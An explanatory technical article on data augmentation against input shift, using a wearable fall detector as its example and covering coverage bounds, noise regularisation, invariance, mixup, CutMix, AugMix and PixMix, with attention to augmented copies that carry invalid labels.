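# Data augmentation as a defence against input shift, and the problem of invalid labels

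## What is input shift, and what does data augmentation do about it?

Data augmentation is a machine learning technique in which developers train a model on altered or generated examples as well as the ones they collected. They use it to enlarge small datasets and to defend against input shift, which is a change in a model's inputs between training and use. In most augmentation, a developer takes a training example, alters it slightly, and adds the copy to the training set with the original's label. This assumes that the alteration doesn't change the correct label, which is usually but not always true.

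### A classifier and its test set

A small device worn on a belt might, for example, classify movement as walking, sitting or falling, and call for help after a fall. Its accelerometer measures acceleration along three perpendicular axes in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity. The output is a time series, a sequence of measurements in time order, with one channel per axis. Software cuts this series into windows a few seconds long, and a classifier assigns each window to one of the three classes. A fall produces a fairly distinctive pattern. According to *Wearable Fall Detection System with Real-Time Localization and Notification Capabilities*, the total acceleration dips below 0.8 g while the body drops and then jumps above 1.4 g as it hits the ground.

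The classifier is a function $f_\theta$ with many adjustable parameters, written $\theta$. To set them, developers need windows whose class they know. Haresamudram, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Past, Present, and Future of Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition using Wearables*, describe how they usually get them: volunteers perform a handful of activities in a laboratory, a camera runs alongside, and somebody labels the sensor stream from the video. This is slow and expensive, so public datasets often cover only 10 to 20 people and a few hours. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th of $n$ windows and $y_i$ for its label. The loss $\ell$ is a number that is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability and large when it gives it a low one. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the average loss small:

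$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

A flexible model can memorise its training windows, so a low training loss does not by itself show that the model will classify new windows correctly. Developers therefore hold back some labelled windows as a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of undisturbed test windows that the classifier gets right.

Clean accuracy predicts performance in use only to the extent that the windows in use resemble the test windows. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that minimising the average loss assumes that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution. This assumption soon stops holding on a real belt.

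### How the inputs change

If a strap slips, or the wearer puts it back on the other way round, the sensor's axes turn. Gravity then shows up in a different channel, although the wearer walks as before. A box-shaped sensor fits its strap in 24 orientations (six faces, four directions each). Tang (2026), in *REFIT*, measured the effect on accuracy using two recordings of people who wore nine sensors. The experimenters attached all nine for the first recording, and each person put on three of them without guidance for the second. Tang trained a classifier on the first recording and tested it on the second, using people who were not in the training data. It classified 54.7% of the windows correctly. Turning the axes back in software raised this to 93.1% without any change to the classifier, and also adjusting the classifier's normalisation to each wearer raised it to 95.5%. So nearly all of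 the loss came from the way the sensors sat on the body.

The sensitivity and zero level of sensors also drift with age and temperature. Tang simulated similar changes with single-sensor classifiers, which were 84.3% accurate on unaltered recordings. Multiplying or dividing the channels by 1.4 or 2.2 cut accuracy to 39.8%, and adding constant offsets cut it to 33.7%. (Rotations lowered it the most, to 19.6%.) Tang chose these magnitudes, so the results show how sensitive such a classifier is to these changes, but not how far sensors drift in practice.

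Differences in sampling rate are also a common problem. The datasets that *HALO* (2026) surveys range from 20 to 100 measurements per second, so a four-second window holds 80 to 400 measurements, and the same footstep could span 10 measurements on one device and 50 on another. *A Study on Hyperparameters Configurations for an Efficient Human Activity Recognition System* (2023) found that a mismatch between training and test rates hurt recognition more for some users than for others, and that it mattered less when the test data had at least 12.5 measurements per second.

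Input also shifts when the sensor is worn on a different part of the body. In *Advancing Location-Invariant and Device-Agnostic Motion Activity Recognition on Wearable Devices*, Adaimi, Bedri and colleagues (2024) trained a model on wrist data and measured its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The model scored 85.78 on the wrist and 23.28 on the ankle. It used only the overall strength of the acceleration, not its direction, so turned axes can't explain the drop.

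An ordinary test set hides most of this shift. If a developer shuffles all the windows and holds back a random tenth, the same people, devices and straps appear in both the training and test data. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) criticises much of the field for testing this way, and cites earlier studies in which performance fell by up to about 40% on unfamiliar users or datasets.

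### Input shift and two changes that resemble it

Let $P(x)$ be the distribution of inputs, that is, how often each kind of window turns up, and let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a window $x$ belongs to class $y$. The second of these is the rule that links an input to its class. Input shift is the case where

$$P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x) \quad\text{while}\quad P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{use}}(y \mid x).$$

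Statisticians call this covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then applied to cartoons of them. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the training set contained no images that looked like it.

The class frequencies, $P(y)$, can change instead, while the appearance of each class, $P(x \mid y)$, stays the same. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) lists this as label shift. Volunteers stage dozens of falls for a training set, whereas a wearer may fall twice a year. The falls look the same as in training but are much rarer, and disturbed copies of the old examples do not correct the proportions.

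The rule that maps inputs to labels can also change, which the same paper calls concept drift. Suppose a care service decides that sliding from a chair to the floor now counts as a fall, but the training data labelled it as sitting. The same trace now needs a different label. Altering the inputs cannot fix this, so somebody has to relabel the data.

In sensor work, input shift is harder to separate from a changed rule than the formulas suggest. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that a simple linear transformation which moves all inputs in one direction can change the rule. For example, if an accelerometer has drifted so badly that it has lost half its sensitivity, a fall may produce the trace that sitting down hard used to produce, so the correct class for that trace has changed since training. Drift is input shift in the strict sense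 only while it is small compared with the gap between the classes.

### Corruptions, natural shifts and attacks

Inputs can change by accident, through ordinary variety in the world, or because somebody wants the classifier to fail.

A corruption is a non-malicious disturbance of the input, such as noise, blur, sensor drift or missing data. Even mild corruptions can lower accuracy. *Breaking feature collapse in self-supervised time series encoders* (2026) tests OTISv2, a model that turns time series into compact numerical summaries for a classifier, and reports that slight noise, occasional spikes, short gaps or a lost channel lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 5.7 percentage points. The noise, whose standard deviation was only 5% of each channel's, lowered accuracy by 3.18 points for OTISv2 but 0.07 for a related model, so the harm depends on the model as well as the disturbance.

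In a natural shift, the data come from a new hospital, country or user, with no fault in the measurement. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems* (2025) observes that people of different age, gender and fitness perform the same activity differently. A frail person's walk, for example, may resemble nothing in a training set of students. Natural shifts are harder to imitate than corruptions because there is a formula for noise but not for the effects of old age on movement.

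An attack is a deliberate change. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, give the usual formal version, a search for the nearest input $x'$ that changes the prediction:

$$\text{minimise } d(x', x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x),$$

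where $d$ is some measure of distance. The true class of $x'$ appears nowhere in this formula. The search takes for granted that an input so close to $x$ still belongs with it. Few people have a motive to attack a fall detector, but the search is useful to its developers anyway, because adversarial training uses it to find the altered examples that the current model handles worst and trains on those.

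### What augmentation adds to training

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Wi-Fi-based Motion Recognition Under Variable Traffic Patterns*, describe data augmentation as adding modified copies of the training series. The collected example is the source example, and the altered copy is the augmented example. In symbols, a transformation $T_\varphi$ with random settings $\varphi$ turns the source $x$ into $T_\varphi(x)$. The settings might be the angle of a rotation or the strength of some noise. If training uses only such copies, with a setting that leaves the source unchanged among the possible draws, the average loss becomes

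$$L_{\text{aug}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\varphi}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(T_\varphi(x_i)),\, y_i\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\varphi$ is the average over the random settings. In practice software draws fresh settings each time an example comes round.

The natural choice is to imitate the shifts one expects. *HiT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model of body movement on data that imitates randomly rotated sensors, altered sensitivity and zero level, added noise and reduced sampling rates, which covers most of the belt sensor's problems. On ten datasets it was not trained on, the model recognised 65.1% of activities on average, against 43.9% for the best earlier system. Augmentation was one of several ingredients, so it doesn't account for the whole gain. Further training on the ten datasets raised the figure to 92.5%, so the imitated shifts had not prepared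 the model for everything. Part of that gap is unrelated to sensors, because without the further training the model had to match movements to the names of activities it had no descriptions of.

The augmented loss uses a transformed input but keeps the original label $y_i$. This relies on the label-preserving assumption that the augmented example still belongs to the same class as the original. A transformation that satisfies this assumption is called label-preserving. When the assumption fails, the augmented example has an invalid label, which doesn't match its new class.

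Whether an altered copy keeps a valid label depends largely on how far it may differ from its source. The perturbation set of an example is the collection of all altered versions that a method may produce. It often contains everything within a maximum distance of the source, called the radius. Two common measures of distance are Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding points, and the maximum norm, which is the largest single difference. For example, one channel of a four-second window at 50 measurements per second contains 200 numbers. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 g is added to them, the copy lies about 0.42 g from its source in Euclidean distance, but no single measurement has moved by much more than 0.1 g. Changing just one measurement by 0.42 g gives the same Euclidean distance and a far larger maximum norm.

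### Two alterations of a fall

That noise is harmless for the belt sensor. In *Simple Fall Criteria for MEMS Sensors*, Ibrahim and Younis (2014) had young volunteers fall onto a mattress and measured the acceleration at the hip along the body. The weakest fall peaked at 3.2 g, while everyday activities other than running and jumping peaked at 1.5 g. A tremble of 0.03 g is too small to make a window from one group look like the other, because the gap between them is 1.7 g.

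Scaling, which multiplies the whole window by one random factor, can make the label wrong. Halving the weakest fall lowers its peak to 1.6 g, and any factor below 0.47 puts it under 1.5 g, among the everyday activities. The training set then contains something like a hard sit-down labelled "fall". *Physically Plausible Data Augmentations for Wearable IMU-based Human Activity Recognition* (2025) draws scaling factors from a normal distribution around 1, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.6. A factor below 0.47 almost never occurs at a standard deviation of 0.1, but it occurs in nearly one draw in five at 0.6.

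Peak acceleration alone doesn't determine whether a scaled copy of a fall still counts as a fall. *Fall Detection with the Support Vector Machine* points out that slipping from a bed or a wheelchair produces less acceleration than falling from a standing position, so a fall recording scaled to half its acceleration might pass for a soft fall. But the copy doesn't record a real soft fall, so its class is doubtful at best.

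Slight noise is not safe for every task either. Um, Pfister and colleagues (2017), in *Data Augmentation of Wearable Sensor Data for Parkinson's Disease Monitoring*, trained a network to tell slowed movement from involuntary movement in patients with Parkinson's disease. Without augmentation, it reached 77.54% accuracy. Random rotations raised this to 82.62%, and combining rotations with two changes to timing raised it to 86.88%. Adding noise left accuracy at 77.52%, and scaling raised it only to 79.46%. Um and colleagues suspect that the noise looked like involuntary movement and that scaling changed the intensity that distinguishes the classes. They did not test either explanation, but both fit the task, in which a tremble may be what separates the two classes.

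Developers seldom check whether the altered copies still match their labels. The smartwatch benchmark *OpenWatch* (2026), for instance, applies scaling, time-warping and smooth noise to hand gestures and describes all of them as label-preserving. Looking at the copies wouldn't settle much either. Anyone can see whether a distorted photograph still shows a cat, but even experts can find it difficult to tell squats from walking in an accelerometer trace, according to Haresamudram and colleagues.

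## Why should training on disturbed examples make a classifier robust?

Suppose for now that every augmented example keeps a valid label. Researchers give three main reasons why training on such examples should prepare a classifier for shifted inputs. The augmented data may include inputs like the shifted ones (coverage). Training on disturbed copies may make the classifier's output less sensitive to small changes of any kind (smoothing). It may also make the output insensitive to one particular change that does not affect the class, such as a rotation of the sensor (invariance).

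### Coverage

If some wearers will put the belt on the wrong way round, it makes sense to train on windows that look as if somebody had worn it that way. A short calculation shows how much protection this buys. Let $q(x)$ be the density of the shifted distribution $Q$, and let $p_{\text{aug}}(x)$ be the density of the augmented training distribution, which results from picking a source example at random and altering it at random. Let $\bar\ell(x)$ be the classifier's average loss on the input $x$. It is the same function under both distributions, because in input shift the rule that links inputs to classes stays the same. Now suppose that $q(x) \le B\,p_{\text{aug}}(x)$ everywhere, for some number $B$. Then

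$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\bar\ell] = \int q(x)\,\bar\ell(x)\,dx = \int \frac{q(x)}{p_{\text{aug}}(x)}\,\bar\ell(x)\,p_{\text{aug}}(x)\,dx \;\le\; B\int \bar\ell(x)\,p_{\text{aug}}(x)\,dx = B\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{aug}}[\bar\ell].$$

The loss on the shifted inputs is at most $B$ times the augmented loss. This bound relies on the loss never being negative.

For example, suppose a fifth of the augmented training distribution comes from $Q$. Then $p_{\text{aug}}(x)$ is at least $0.2\,q(x)$, so $B$ is 5, and an augmented loss of 0.02 guarantees a shifted loss of at most 0.10. The shifted loss reaches 0.10 only if the classifier makes all its errors on the shifted fifth, and it is 0.02 if the errors are spread evenly.

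The guarantee weakens as the developer covers more disturbances. If augmentation rotates each window to one of the sensor's 24 possible orientations with equal probability, each orientation makes up a twenty-fourth of the training distribution. $B$ is then 24 for a wearer who always uses the same orientation, and an augmented error rate of 2% guarantees only that this wearer's error rate is at most 48%. If wearers use all 24 orientations equally often, $B$ is 1 for the whole population.

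When $Q$ contains inputs that the augmentation never produces, no finite $B$ exists and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound also uses the loss over the whole augmented distribution, which can be much higher than the loss on the training set. A network could memorise every turned copy of twenty volunteers' windows and still fail on a new volunteer. To estimate the loss over the augmented distribution, a developer has to apply the same random alterations to windows from people held back from training.

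### Smoothing

Smoothing, unlike coverage, gives a reason to expect a benefit against disturbances that nobody simulated, or at least small ones. Bishop (1995) showed in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* that adding a little random noise to the inputs has nearly the same effect as penalising the model when its output changes steeply with the input.

Take a model with a single output $f(x)$, a target value $t$, and the squared error $\tfrac12 (f(x)-t)^2$. Add noise $\xi$ to the input, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, drawn independently for each measurement. For small noise, a Taylor expansion gives

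$$f(x+\xi) \approx f(x) + \xi^\top \nabla f(x) + \tfrac12\, \xi^\top H(x)\, \xi,$$

where $\nabla f$ is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each input, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Substituting this into the error and averaging over the noise removes the terms that are linear in $\xi$. Up to order $\sigma^2$, what remains is

$$\tfrac12 (f(x)-t)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\big(f(x)-t\big)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(x).$$

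Bishop's main step was to get rid of the last term. With plenty of data and a flexible model, the best $f(x)$ is the average target at $x$, apart from a correction of order $\sigma^2$. Averaged over the targets, $f(x)-t$ is therefore itself of order $\sigma^2$, and the last term shrinks to order $\sigma^4$. So training with noise minimises, to a good approximation,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12 (f(x)-t)^2\Big] + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2 .$$

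The penalty is half the mean squared change that the noise causes in the output. With noise of 0.03 g and a gradient of length 10 per g, the output typically changes by 0.3, which adds 0.045 to the error. With a gradient of length 1 per g, the change is typically 0.03 and the penalty is a hundred times smaller.

Bishop derived a similar penalty for cross-entropy, the loss most classifiers use. For two classes, the penalty is $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\lVert\nabla a\rVert^2\big]$, where $a(x)$ is the raw score that the model converts into a probability $p$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when both classes are equally probable and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%, so the noise mostly flattens the score near the boundary between the classes. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) points out that in logistic regression the penalty favours confident predictions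 as well as small weights. For linear regression with squared error, the gradient is the vector of weights, and the penalty matches the expected effect of the noise exactly rather than approximately.

A model with a small gradient changes its output little under any small disturbance, including a kind that was absent from training. But many shifts aren't small. Turning the sensor so that gravity passes from one channel to another changes 400 of the 600 numbers in a four-second window by about 1 g each, which moves the window about 20 g in Euclidean distance. Noise of 0.03 g on all three channels moves it only about 0.73 g. A small gradient within 0.73 g of the training windows is therefore very weak evidence of how the classifier behaves 20 g away.

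Developers could also add the penalty directly to the loss instead of adding noise. Noise is easier to program, but Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) noted in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* that it requires presenting the examples many more times, because training has to average the noise out.

### Neighbourhoods instead of points

Chapelle, Weston and colleagues (2000), in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, put noise and other alterations into one framework. Ordinary training treats the world as if it consisted of exactly the $n$ collected inputs. Chapelle and colleagues replace each input $x_i$ with a distribution $P_{x_i}$ over its neighbourhood, or vicinity, and minimise the vicinal risk:

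$$R_{\text{vic}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int \ell\big(f(x), y_i\big)\,dP_{x_i}(x).$$

If $P_{x_i}$ is the distribution of randomly altered copies of $x_i$, this is the augmented loss. Gaussian noise gives a round neighbourhood, while small rotations or translations give one stretched in directions that don't change the class. On this view, augmentation is a guess about where further examples would have fallen, and a good guess can make even a very flexible model generalise well.

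They tested the idea with linear classifiers on a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements per case. With 10 training examples, a standard support vector machine misclassified 11.1% of cases. Vicinal training reduced this to 10.8% when all neighbourhoods were the same size, and to 9.6% when each was scaled to the distance of the five nearest examples. With 80 examples, the difference was small: 4.0% for the standard machine and 3.7% for vicinal training. This fits the idea that the neighbourhoods stand in for missing data. But the test cases came from the same dataset, so the experiment is evidence about generalisation, not about shift.

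Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, connect smoothing to shift through the model's parameters. They argue that a small change in the input has much the same effect on the output as some small change in the parameters. If augmentation keeps the loss low throughout a ball around each input, the loss should also stay low when the parameters change slightly, a condition called a flat minimum. From this they bound the loss on a new input distribution by the sum of the augmented training loss, a term for model complexity that shrinks as the augmentation covers a wider ball, and half the divergence between the original and new input distributions.

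That divergence is a weakness of the bound because it compares the new inputs with the original training data, so augmentation doesn't reduce it. If gravity always lies in one channel during training and always in another during use, the two distributions don't overlap and half the divergence equals 1. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative in the case where rotated copies ought to help most, and coverage explains that case better.

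### Invariance

Turning a sensor, unlike adding noise, can be undone exactly. The 24 orientations form a mathematical group, meaning that any two turns in a row are equivalent to a single turn in the set, and each turn has an inverse. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) analyses augmentation with such transformations.

They start from the assumption that transforming the data leaves its distribution unchanged, so that $gX$ is distributed like $X$ for every transformation $g$ in the group. (Here $X$ includes the label, which the transformation doesn't touch.) For any function $f$ of the data, they define its average over all transformed versions of $x$ as $\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}_g f(gx)$. The expected value of $\bar f(X)$ equals that of $f(X)$, because each $gX$ has the same distribution as $X$. The variance splits into two parts:

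$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(X) = \mathrm{Var}\,\bar f(X) + \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{Var}_g\, f(gX)\big].$$

Averaging removes the second part. If $f$ is the loss, the augmented loss estimates the same quantity as the ordinary loss, but with less random error, much as if the developer had collected more data. The error falls most when the loss varies a lot between transformed versions of an example.

In one of their simulations, the task is to estimate the mean of a vector with 100 entries from a single noisy observation, given that the mean is the same forwards and backwards. Averaging the observation with its reversed copy halves the squared error, because it combines two independent measurements of each entry of the mean. Symmetries with more transformations can bring larger gains. For a simplified two-layer network whose inputs may shift circularly, the gain in statistical efficiency grew in proportion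 to the input's length.

The belt sensor only partly meets this assumption. Turning the sensor doesn't change whether somebody fell, but if every volunteer wore it the same way, the turned windows are not distributed like the recorded ones. Chen and colleagues show that augmentation then introduces a bias, which depends on how far the transformed data are from the original data. Augmentation improves accuracy on the original distribution only if it reduces variance enough to outweigh this bias.

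The original distribution is the wrong target for a developer who expects turned sensors. A window and a quarter-turned copy of it produce the same 24 windows when each is turned in all 24 ways. Augmentation with all 24 turns therefore produces the same training data whichever way the volunteers wore the sensor, so the recording orientation no longer affects what the classifier learns. But the classifier treats the 24 copies alike only to the extent that it fits them.

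Chen and colleagues exclude noise from this account because adding noise always changes a distribution. They attribute the benefit of noise to smoothing.

### What has to be true

These arguments all depend, to different degrees, on the developer having foreseen the disturbance. The coverage argument requires a simulation that produces inputs like the new ones, and the invariance argument requires the right group of transformations. Only the smoothing argument extends to unforeseen disturbances, and only if they are small.

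The model must also fit the augmented data. With $B$ equal to 5, an augmented error rate of 20% gives a bound of 100%, which guarantees nothing. A small network that is accurate on one orientation may lack the capacity for 24. Training on the worst alteration of each example instead of a random one changes which errors count, but the model must still fit the altered examples.

Finally, the labels must be correct. Suppose the classifier disagrees with 2% of the augmented labels, and a further 3% of the labels are invalid. Its true error rate on the augmented data could be 5%, so with $B = 5$ the bound rises from 10% to 25%. Smoothing fails when a neighbourhood extends into another class, because the penalty then flattens the output where it should change. Enforcing invariance to a real difference between classes, such as the strength of a movement, does similar harm.

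### When correct labels are not enough

Even with correct labels, augmented data can differ so much from real data that training on them does more harm than good. *A Mathematics Framework of Artificial Shifted Population Risk* (2025) treats augmentation as training on an artificially shifted population and criticises earlier theory for leaving out the gap between that population and the real one.

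Xu, Noy and colleagues (2020), in *WeMix*, had already estimated when this gap matters. They measure the mismatch between real and augmented inputs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\delta_P = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{aug}}(x)}\right],$$

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as real inputs become rarer in the augmented data. They then bound how far the loss on real data can remain above its minimum. After enough training on augmented data, the bound is of order $\delta_P/\mu$. For training on $n$ real examples alone, it is of order $\beta\log n/(n\mu^2)$. Here $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters move, and $\mu$ sets how steep the loss must be wherever it is above its minimum. Real data alone have the better bound once

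$$\delta_P \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\beta\log n}{n\,\mu}.$$

The threshold falls as the dataset grows, since $\log n/n$ is about sixty times smaller for 100,000 examples than for 1,000. So a crude augmentation that helps a classifier trained on a small dataset could hurt one trained on a large dataset.

However, this compares two upper bounds, and the actual losses may rank the other way. The coverage argument suggests that the bound for augmented data is often pessimistic. If half of the augmented distribution is unaltered examples, $B$ is 2 for real data, so a model with almost no loss on augmented data also has almost no loss on real data. Mismatch should therefore hurt mainly when the model can't fit all its training data.

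In their own experiment with correct labels, Xu and colleagues found little loss of accuracy. They trained a network on small photographs with randomly altered contrast and tested it on unaltered ones. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy was 77.90% with the contrast changes and 78.07% without them, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, accuracy rose slightly, from 95.51% to 95.66%. Accuracy fell much more, from 76.97% to 60.36%, when they blended ten photographs into one, but that method also blends the labels.

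Their remedy, AugDrop, trains on augmented data for most of the run and then on only the original data at the end. With the contrast changes, it reached 78.40% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 95.93% on CIFAR-10. They tested only on unaltered photographs, so these results don't show whether finishing on the original data reduces robustness.

Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The geometry of invariant learning*, describe a similar trade-off in terms of the greatest distance that a transformation can move an input. Increasing this distance makes the model depend less on individual training examples, but it also takes the augmented data further from the real distribution and makes the result depend more on which transformations happen to come up. According to their theory, a moderate distance is best, though what counts as moderate depends on the task.

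### Why developers use it so often

Augmentation has several alternatives, but most of them need something that developers often lack. Reweighting, the classical statistical answer to input shift, gives more weight to collected examples that resemble the new inputs. The weights are the density ratio $r(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, where $p$ is the density of the collected inputs and $q$ is the density of the new ones. The identity behind the coverage bound shows that the weighted training loss equals, on average, the loss in the new setting.

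To estimate the ratio, a developer needs inputs from the new setting. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025), for example, assumes an unlabelled sample of them. According to *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026), errors in the ratio can make the estimated loss wrong by as much as the largest possible loss times the average error in the ratio. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing theory assumes a ratio that is bounded or known exactly.

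Reweighting also can't create missing examples, but augmentation can. If no volunteer wore the sensor upside down, there are no upside-down windows to give more weight to. Reweighting may also be unnecessary where the ratio is bounded. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) notes that a model fitted only to the original data can then approach its best possible loss in the new setting at the same rate as in the old one. But this depends on the fitting method. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) finds that an unweighted method with a suitably tuned penalty achieves the best possible rate, while unpenalised least squares can be far from the right answer.

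Adapting the classifier at test time can work very well. Tang's software correction of turned sensors, for instance, recovered most of the lost accuracy without retraining. But the device has to determine each sensor's orientation, and adjusting the normalisation to a wearer takes data from that wearer, which a fall detector may not have much of when it first has to work. Augmentation happens before the device ships and adds no computation afterwards.

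Another option is to build the invariance into the network's architecture. Bouyahia and colleagues observe that such designs are specific to a task and take a lot of compute to run, and that some recent models for protein folding and molecular structure use ordinary networks with augmentation instead. Augmentation doesn't require changing the architecture. It also doesn't require computing or storing every altered copy of each example, because one random alteration per example gives, on average, the same training update as the full augmented loss, as Chen and colleagues show.

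Larger pretraining sets can supply real variety that no formula imitates, such as the gait of frail people. Adhikarla and colleagues discuss two defences against shift: augmentation and transfer learning, in which a model trained on one dataset is the starting point for training on another. They also warn that growing datasets bring more kinds of shift to handle at once. The main obstacle for wearable sensors is the shortage of labelled recordings. Developers can also combine transfer learning with augmentation, as Li and colleagues did with HiT.

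## How are augmented examples made without an adversary?

The simplest way to make an augmented example is to alter a source example at random, without checking how the current classifier responds. Developers choose the kinds of alteration and their ranges in advance. Other methods blend collected examples or train a second model to generate new ones. All of these methods rely on the assumption that some property of the input can change without changing the class, but the property differs from method to method.

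### Crops, flips and colour changes

*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard recipe for the CIFAR datasets, whose photographs are 32 by 32 pixels. Software adds a border of zeros, cuts out a 32-by-32 piece at a random position, and mirrors it left to right half the time. A four-pixel border allows 81 positions, so one photograph has 162 versions, counting mirror images. For ImageNet, which has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the software cuts out a piece of random size, resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels and mirrors it at random.

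Colour changes alter the pixel values but not the shapes. Multiplying every value by a random factor changes the brightness, and multiplying each value's distance from the image's mean changes the contrast. These transformations keep the label valid only if the class doesn't depend on the object's position, the direction it faces or the lighting. Cropping also requires that enough of the object stays in the picture.

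### AugMix

Applying many operations in a row gives more variety, but the result soon stops looking like a photograph. AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, introduced, instead runs a few short chains of operations side by side and blends the results:

1. Draw three random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to 1.
2. For each weight, pick one to three random operations, such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of colour levels, and apply them in a row to the original $x$.
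3. Add up the three results according to their weights.
4. Draw a number $m$ between 0 and 1 and blend the sum with the original:

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x).$$

With the default settings, the original makes up half of the final image on average and each chain a sixth.

Training uses two such copies of each photograph. If $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the classifier's output probabilities for the original and the two copies, and $M$ is their average, the loss is

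$$\ell(p_0, y) + \frac{\gamma}{3}\Big(\mathrm{KL}[p_0\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_1\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_2\,\|\,M]\Big),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the second term. That term, without $\gamma$, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero if the classifier gives all three images the same probabilities. If there are two classes and the classifier gives the correct one 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.11.

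The loss uses the label $y$ only for the original, but it also trains the classifier to treat the copies like the original. AugMix therefore still assumes that blending a few mild distortions does not change the class.

Hendrycks and colleagues also left out some obvious operations, including noise, blur and changes in contrast and brightness. Their test set contained those corruptions, and they wanted to test the classifier on corruptions it had not been trained on.

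### Blending the labels too

Instead of assuming that a copy keeps its source's class, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, blend two random training examples and also blend their labels:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Each original label is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, blending a dog image with a cat image gives a double exposure with the label "0.7 dog, 0.3 cat". This is called a soft label because it spreads probability over several classes.

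Software draws the blending weight $\lambda$ from a Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution. On ImageNet, values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.4 worked best, and large values made the model underfit. With $\alpha = 0.2$, about two thirds of the blends take more than 90% from one photograph. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, which makes every $\lambda$ equally likely. Blending only examples of the same class didn't produce the same gains, so the intermediate labels seem to matter.

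Mixup assumes that the correct label changes linearly between any two inputs. Nobody can check this against real examples, because there are no real animals that should be labelled 70% dog.

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, developed it from Cutout, which blanks out part of a picture and keeps the label. They objected that blank pixels teach the network nothing. Their formula is

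$$\tilde x = M \odot x_A + (1-M)\odot x_B, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)y_B,$$

where the mask $M$ is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The software first draws $\lambda$ and then makes the rectangle $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times as wide and as high as the picture, so that it covers a share $1-\lambda$ of the area. In a 224-by-224 picture with $\lambda = 0.75$, the rectangle is 112 by 112 pixels and the label is three quarters $y_A$ and one quarter $y_B$.

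CutMix assumes that a class's share of the picture equals its share of the area. If the rectangle contains only the grass behind a dog, the label is still one quarter dog. The method remains in use. For example, *The Impact of CutMix on Reliability and Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) applies the same formula to street scenes, for models that assign a class to every pixel.

### Fractals and damaged networks

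PixMix blends photographs with pictures that belong to no class. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues collected 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that strongly activate particular neurons in a network. PixMix starts with the original photograph half the time and with a randomly altered version otherwise. It then does zero to four rounds of mixing. In each round, it picks either a newly altered copy of the photograph or a picture from the collection, and adds it to the current image or multiplies the two, with random weights. In the researchers' simplified code, about 39% of the results contain no fractal or visualisation.

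PixMix mixes a photograph with a fractal and keeps the photograph's label. This assumes that the fractal adds structure without adding or hiding evidence about the class. A fractal that covers too much of the photograph can hide that evidence.

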